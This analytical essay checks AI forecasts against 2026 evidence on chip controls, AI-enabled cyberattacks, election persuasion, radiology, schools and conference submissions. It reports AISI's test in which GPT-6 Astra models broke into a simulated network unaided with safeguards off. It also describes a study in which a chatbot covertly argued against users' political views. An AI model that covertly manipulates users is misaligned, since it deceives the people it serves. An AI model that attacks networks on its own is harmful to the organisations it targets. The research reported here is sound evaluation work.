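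China still has less computing power for AI than the United States. Chinese developers can copy methods and learn from American models, so the seven-month gap between the two countries' models does not measure this shortage. The security specialist Carlos Perez told The Cipher Brief that China has models it has not released, which could make the real gap smaller. Nobody knows how large either gap would be without the controls.

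The controls limited China's access to computing power, but less than forecast, because Chinese companies could rent chips, replace them or copy the results. Pimpale allows for replacement and copying, and he suspects that American secrets leak to China fast enough to outweigh the controls. But he doesn't discuss renting, which the November rule addresses.

His opposite forecast, that both countries will probably make all their own advanced chips by 2030, making controls irrelevant, depends on future U.S. policy. He notes that some Americans want to ban sales of the older ASML machines as well. If China lost access to those machines before it could build its own, the controls could work for longer than he expects.

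## Field evidence: AI in cyberattack, persuasion and institutions

Nobody has tried an AI-enabled first strike, but criminals, campaigners, doctors and students already use AI every day. Forecasters made predictions with specific dates about all four groups, and enough time has passed to check some of those predictions.

The defenders of a computer network will keep changing their methods to make an attacker's AI fail. Hospitals and schools are usually not trying to defeat AI, but they can still make a forecast wrong by absorbing AI into their ordinary work, limiting it or using it badly.

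### Two British forecasts

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's computer security agency, published two forecasts that can now be checked. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. The agency expected unskilled attackers to gain most, mainly through more convincing fraudulent emails, but to get no help from AI in moving between machines inside a network. It assumed no great breakthrough in AI and expected defenders' own use of AI to offset part of the harm, though it could not say how much.

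The second, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), contains an unusually explicit static forecast. "Assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations", the agency saw a "realistic possibility" (40 to 50 per cent on the British government's scale of probability words) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. It also predicted a divide between systems that kept pace with AI and a large number that did not. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely (25 to 35 per cent on the same scale) before 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part.

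### A network with nobody on guard

That last judgement now looks wrong. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find in earlier simulations, but not in this one. Three OpenAI models tried to break in without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

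| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier simulation, with a planted route, only in April. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

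This test is strong evidence that a model can attack a hardened network from start to finish on its own, earlier than the NCSC thought likely. But it does not predict what would happen at a defended company, and AISI did not say it did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. The network had automated controls, but no security team watched it or responded. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a first foothold would, though without any passwords.

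An invented example shows why the missing security team matters most. Suppose an intrusion takes 40 steps, and each step has a 2 per cent chance of alerting a defender who then cuts the attacker off. The intruder finishes 45 per cent of the time, or 13 per cent if the chance of an alert is 5 per cent. On a network where nobody responds, the intruder would finish every time, so a perfect score there is consistent with either success rate against defenders.

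AISI also called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do more with other instructions or more time. That is right about what the models can do, but the result doesn't set a minimum for their success against people who fight back. AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately, which will remove the head start but won't by itself add a defender. One of the institute's staff had already listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the faults of older tests, in a talk summarised in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025).

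### What defenders change

A test with human attackers gives some idea of the difference a security team makes. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had its own staff attack two organisations at the same time with the same methods, and published the results in August 2026. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that defenders at a water utility caught the first malicious file and took the three affected machines off the network after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At a government services body, nobody responded, and the attackers eventually read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them.

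Yet the attackers took over the Windows network at both. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, the utility's quick response forced them off their first route. CISA then let them restart as if they already had a foothold, much as AISI's error did for the models, and they found other routes through cloud settings and accounts with excessive privileges. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one of those accounts did not require a second proof of identity at login. CISA still judged that the defenders' actions "helped prevent wider compromise".

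These are only two cases, both with human attackers, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate for AI. But they show that AISI's result is most likely to apply to organisations where nobody reads the alerts, because those are in practice close to Zero Energy. It is less likely to apply to an organisation that reacts within 20 minutes, particularly against a model that typically needs 15 hours.

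Tests on real products point to other limits. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the tasks labelled easy, 30 per cent of the medium, 39 per cent of the hard and none of the elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent, and also none of the elite. The labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, since Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. The scores don't contradict AISI's, because an intruder often needs a careless setting or a stray password more than an unknown flaw.

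### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts could see a surge in discovered flaws but not yet a matching rise in their exploitation. On 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The two statements may differ because they count different things, since most of the AI-assisted attacks used old weaknesses, or because reports of September's attacks arrived late.

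The marked rise began about eight months after the January 2024 forecast's two-year period ended. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, because attackers were already using AI by then. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) noted growing evidence of AI in real attacks, most of it from AI companies' own analyses. But the 2024 forecasters were mostly thinking of better fraudulent emails, whereas by the autumn of 2026 the tools were agents that searched for weaknesses by themselves.

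*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combined software that security testers had written for their own work with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The most common tool, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that later ones might be stealthier. Defenders can therefore counter the current tools with existing methods, but attackers could adapt by making them harder to detect.

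The agency's annual review says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own the network and can monitor and change it. But David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, warned that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on automated defences. Both may be right, as the review also says that defenders must invest to gain their advantage.

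The government has begun to do so. It has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents meant to detect and block attacks, and £70 million for a centre that will search the country's infrastructure for flaws. Searching is the part that already works. A pilot on government systems found hundreds of possible problems, some critical. In a two-week trial, AISI used AI models to search a copy of its own research platform and found a cloud setting that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

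### Twice as many flaws

Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent.

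At a steady share of 1.4 per cent, attackers exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000, so when the total doubles, the number exploited roughly doubles too. Someone who assumed that attackers could handle only 700 flaws a year would have expected the share to fall to 0.7 per cent. It didn't, which suggests that attackers' capacity grew with the supply. They may also pick out the most useful flaws, and a longer list contains more of those.

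The doubling is partly good news, because people can repair a flaw once it is recorded, and many of these had been in software for years. The number of exploited flaws also does not measure how many victims each one had.

The NCSC had warned of the surge in May, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, predicted a "Patch Wave", a large volume of security updates that organisations would have to install, according to ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026). By November the agency's head could point to single updates with hundreds of fixes and to more than a thousand repairs in one month to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

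Fixing software flaws has been slower than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of those its AI had found, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That makes 4 per cent fixed, though some maintainers may have made repairs that the list doesn't show.

### Organisations that reply late

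A security update protects only the organizations that install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and fall behind on updates. It cites a British government survey in which 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication and 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year.

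Attackers already exploit published software flaws within days. If they need five days and AI cuts that to one, a firm that updates after two weeks is exposed for 13 days instead of nine. A firm that updates after 90 days is exposed for 89 days instead of 85, which is hardly a change. The slow firm was protected because few attackers bothered with it.

Murphy and Stone argue that AI will remove that protection. Skilled criminals are scarce, so they have tended to choose targets that repay their time. If an attack on a small firm has a one in ten chance of yielding $20,000, it is worth $2,000 on average, which does not justify $5,000 of skilled labour. A run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in AISI's test, and at that cost the attack would be profitable. This comparison favours the attacker, because AISI's models worked without safeguards or defenders and a criminal has other costs. But the cost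 would have to rise about twelvefold before the attack stopped being profitable.

This also limits an influential theory of the offense-defense balance in computer security. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers gain at first, and defenders gain once spending is high enough to find nearly every flaw. Murphy and Stone don't dispute the logic, but they object that many firms will not spend more until after a successful attack, so defenders' gains may come very late for those firms. The NCSC's predicted divide looks sound on this evidence.

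One firm's neglect can also harm others. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee model connected institutions facing an attacker who chooses his targets. In their model, each institution spends too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to its neighbours. The paper's numbers are only illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee also find that institutions relying on the same AI model share its weaknesses, which is a danger for any national network of defensive agents that runs on one model.

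### Changing the locks early

Defenders sometimes act before an attack comes. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the newer American post-quantum standards were unaffected. Three days earlier the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. The two companies brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027.

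A static forecast would estimate how much an attacker could read if everyone kept the old encryption. In this case, defenders began responding before any known attack, which was possible only because the replacement already existed. Cryptographers had spent years designing it to resist a different threat, future quantum computers, and the American standards agency had published the first versions in August 2024.

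Existing standards don't guarantee a quick switch. The standards agency's draft timetable allowed the older methods until 2035, and every browser, bank and server must change its software or equipment. Switching also won't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded, because they can keep them and wait for a way to read them.

### Elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum reported that the experts it surveyed ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It pointed to AI as a source and noted that close to three billion people would vote in that time.

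Studies of the 2024 elections found much less AI disinformation than this suggested. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections together. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Neither count covers private conversations with chatbots, which leave no public trace.

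Countermeasures explain little of this, because voters were already hard to persuade. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that contact from American campaigns had an average effect of about zero on whom people chose in general elections. A better tool for persuasion therefore had a very small effect to improve on.

The forecast has held up well on performance. Bengio and colleagues reported that, in experiments, AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human writing. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

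In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested AI's ability to persuade people outside a planned conversation. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single, openly persuasive conversation.

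The gap may partly reflect how much argument people heard, since the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up. The larger figure applies only to people who have the conversation, and outside an experiment they must choose to have it. If 5 per cent of voters did, and it moved them as much as it moved the volunteers, average opinion would shift by about 1 point. If the rival campaign then reached 4 per cent with an equally persuasive chatbot, the net shift would be 0.2 points. A change of opinion about one policy also may not change how someone votes.

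A rival campaign has no reason to answer covert persuasion that it doesn't know about, and the small figure doesn't reflect this advantage. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could move opinion slightly for a long time before anyone replied, and a 1-point shift is enough to decide a close election.

It is too early to tell whether AI changed votes in the American midterms of November 2026. Before the vote, 21 per cent of adults told the AP-NORC polling centre that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. NPR reported a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 14 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. These figures indicate how many voters AI could reach and how often it misinformed them by mistake, but they don't measure its effect on votes.

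### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

The ten years have passed, and hospitals still compete for radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in September 2025 that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology that year. Average pay was about $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015.

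Hinton was closer to right about what the machines could do. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, published in The Lancet in January 2026, compared radiologists who used AI to read breast scans with the usual practice of two radiologists and no AI. The radiologists with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent under the usual practice, with no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that using AI cut reading work by 44 per cent.

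No opponent was trying to defeat the technology, but hospitals absorbed it without the predicted effect. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors. If AI cut all reading time by 44 per cent, radiologists' total work would fall by about 16 per cent, and a 19 per cent rise in the number of patients scanned would offset that. Breast screening is only one kind of reading, so the true saving could be smaller or larger. Regulators and insurers also slowed attempts to do without radiologists.

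Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may be right. But a forecast that hospitals will always need as many radiologists as they do now would also assume, as his did, that hospitals won't change.

### Schools

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the writer Stephen Marche declared in The Atlantic that the college essay was dead. He was right that a machine could now write one, but the essay's survival depended on how teachers responded, and many went back to having students write by hand in class. The Wall Street Journal reported that by 2025, sales of the blue booklets American students use for written exams had risen 80 per cent in two years at the campus shop in Berkeley. The quickest response was an older method, as it was in 1973 when Israel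 used infantry to protect its tanks.

School authorities have been less consistent. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and lifted the block four months later. In September 2026 it banned elementary and middle school pupils from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, according to Education Week. These are the two largest school districts in the United States.

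The schools are limiting AI because they think it may stop children from learning, not because they want to defeat it. Some students do behave like opponents, but they want to defeat the ban, and a school can't see what they do on their phones at home.

Officials also have little evidence to go on. A Stanford review in November 2026 found 1,686 papers on AI and learning, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. On that evidence, a blanket ban would stop the more promising uses along with the less promising ones.

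### A conference with twice as many papers

Universities face a related problem with research. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in its rules for 2027 that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under the authors' names and required a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

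The two previous conferences each drew about 800 papers. In November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. There might have been more without the rules, but a limit of five papers per author restricts only the most prolific, and the total still doubles if everyone who used to send one paper sends two. If each paper needs three reviews, the committee must now find about 5,000 reviews, up from about 2,400.

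The video rule is more interesting because it tests the author's understanding, which AI does not supply automatically. But an author can ask an AI to write the script. A group of theory faculty has proposed a stricter test, in which hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and question candidates on how well they understand them.
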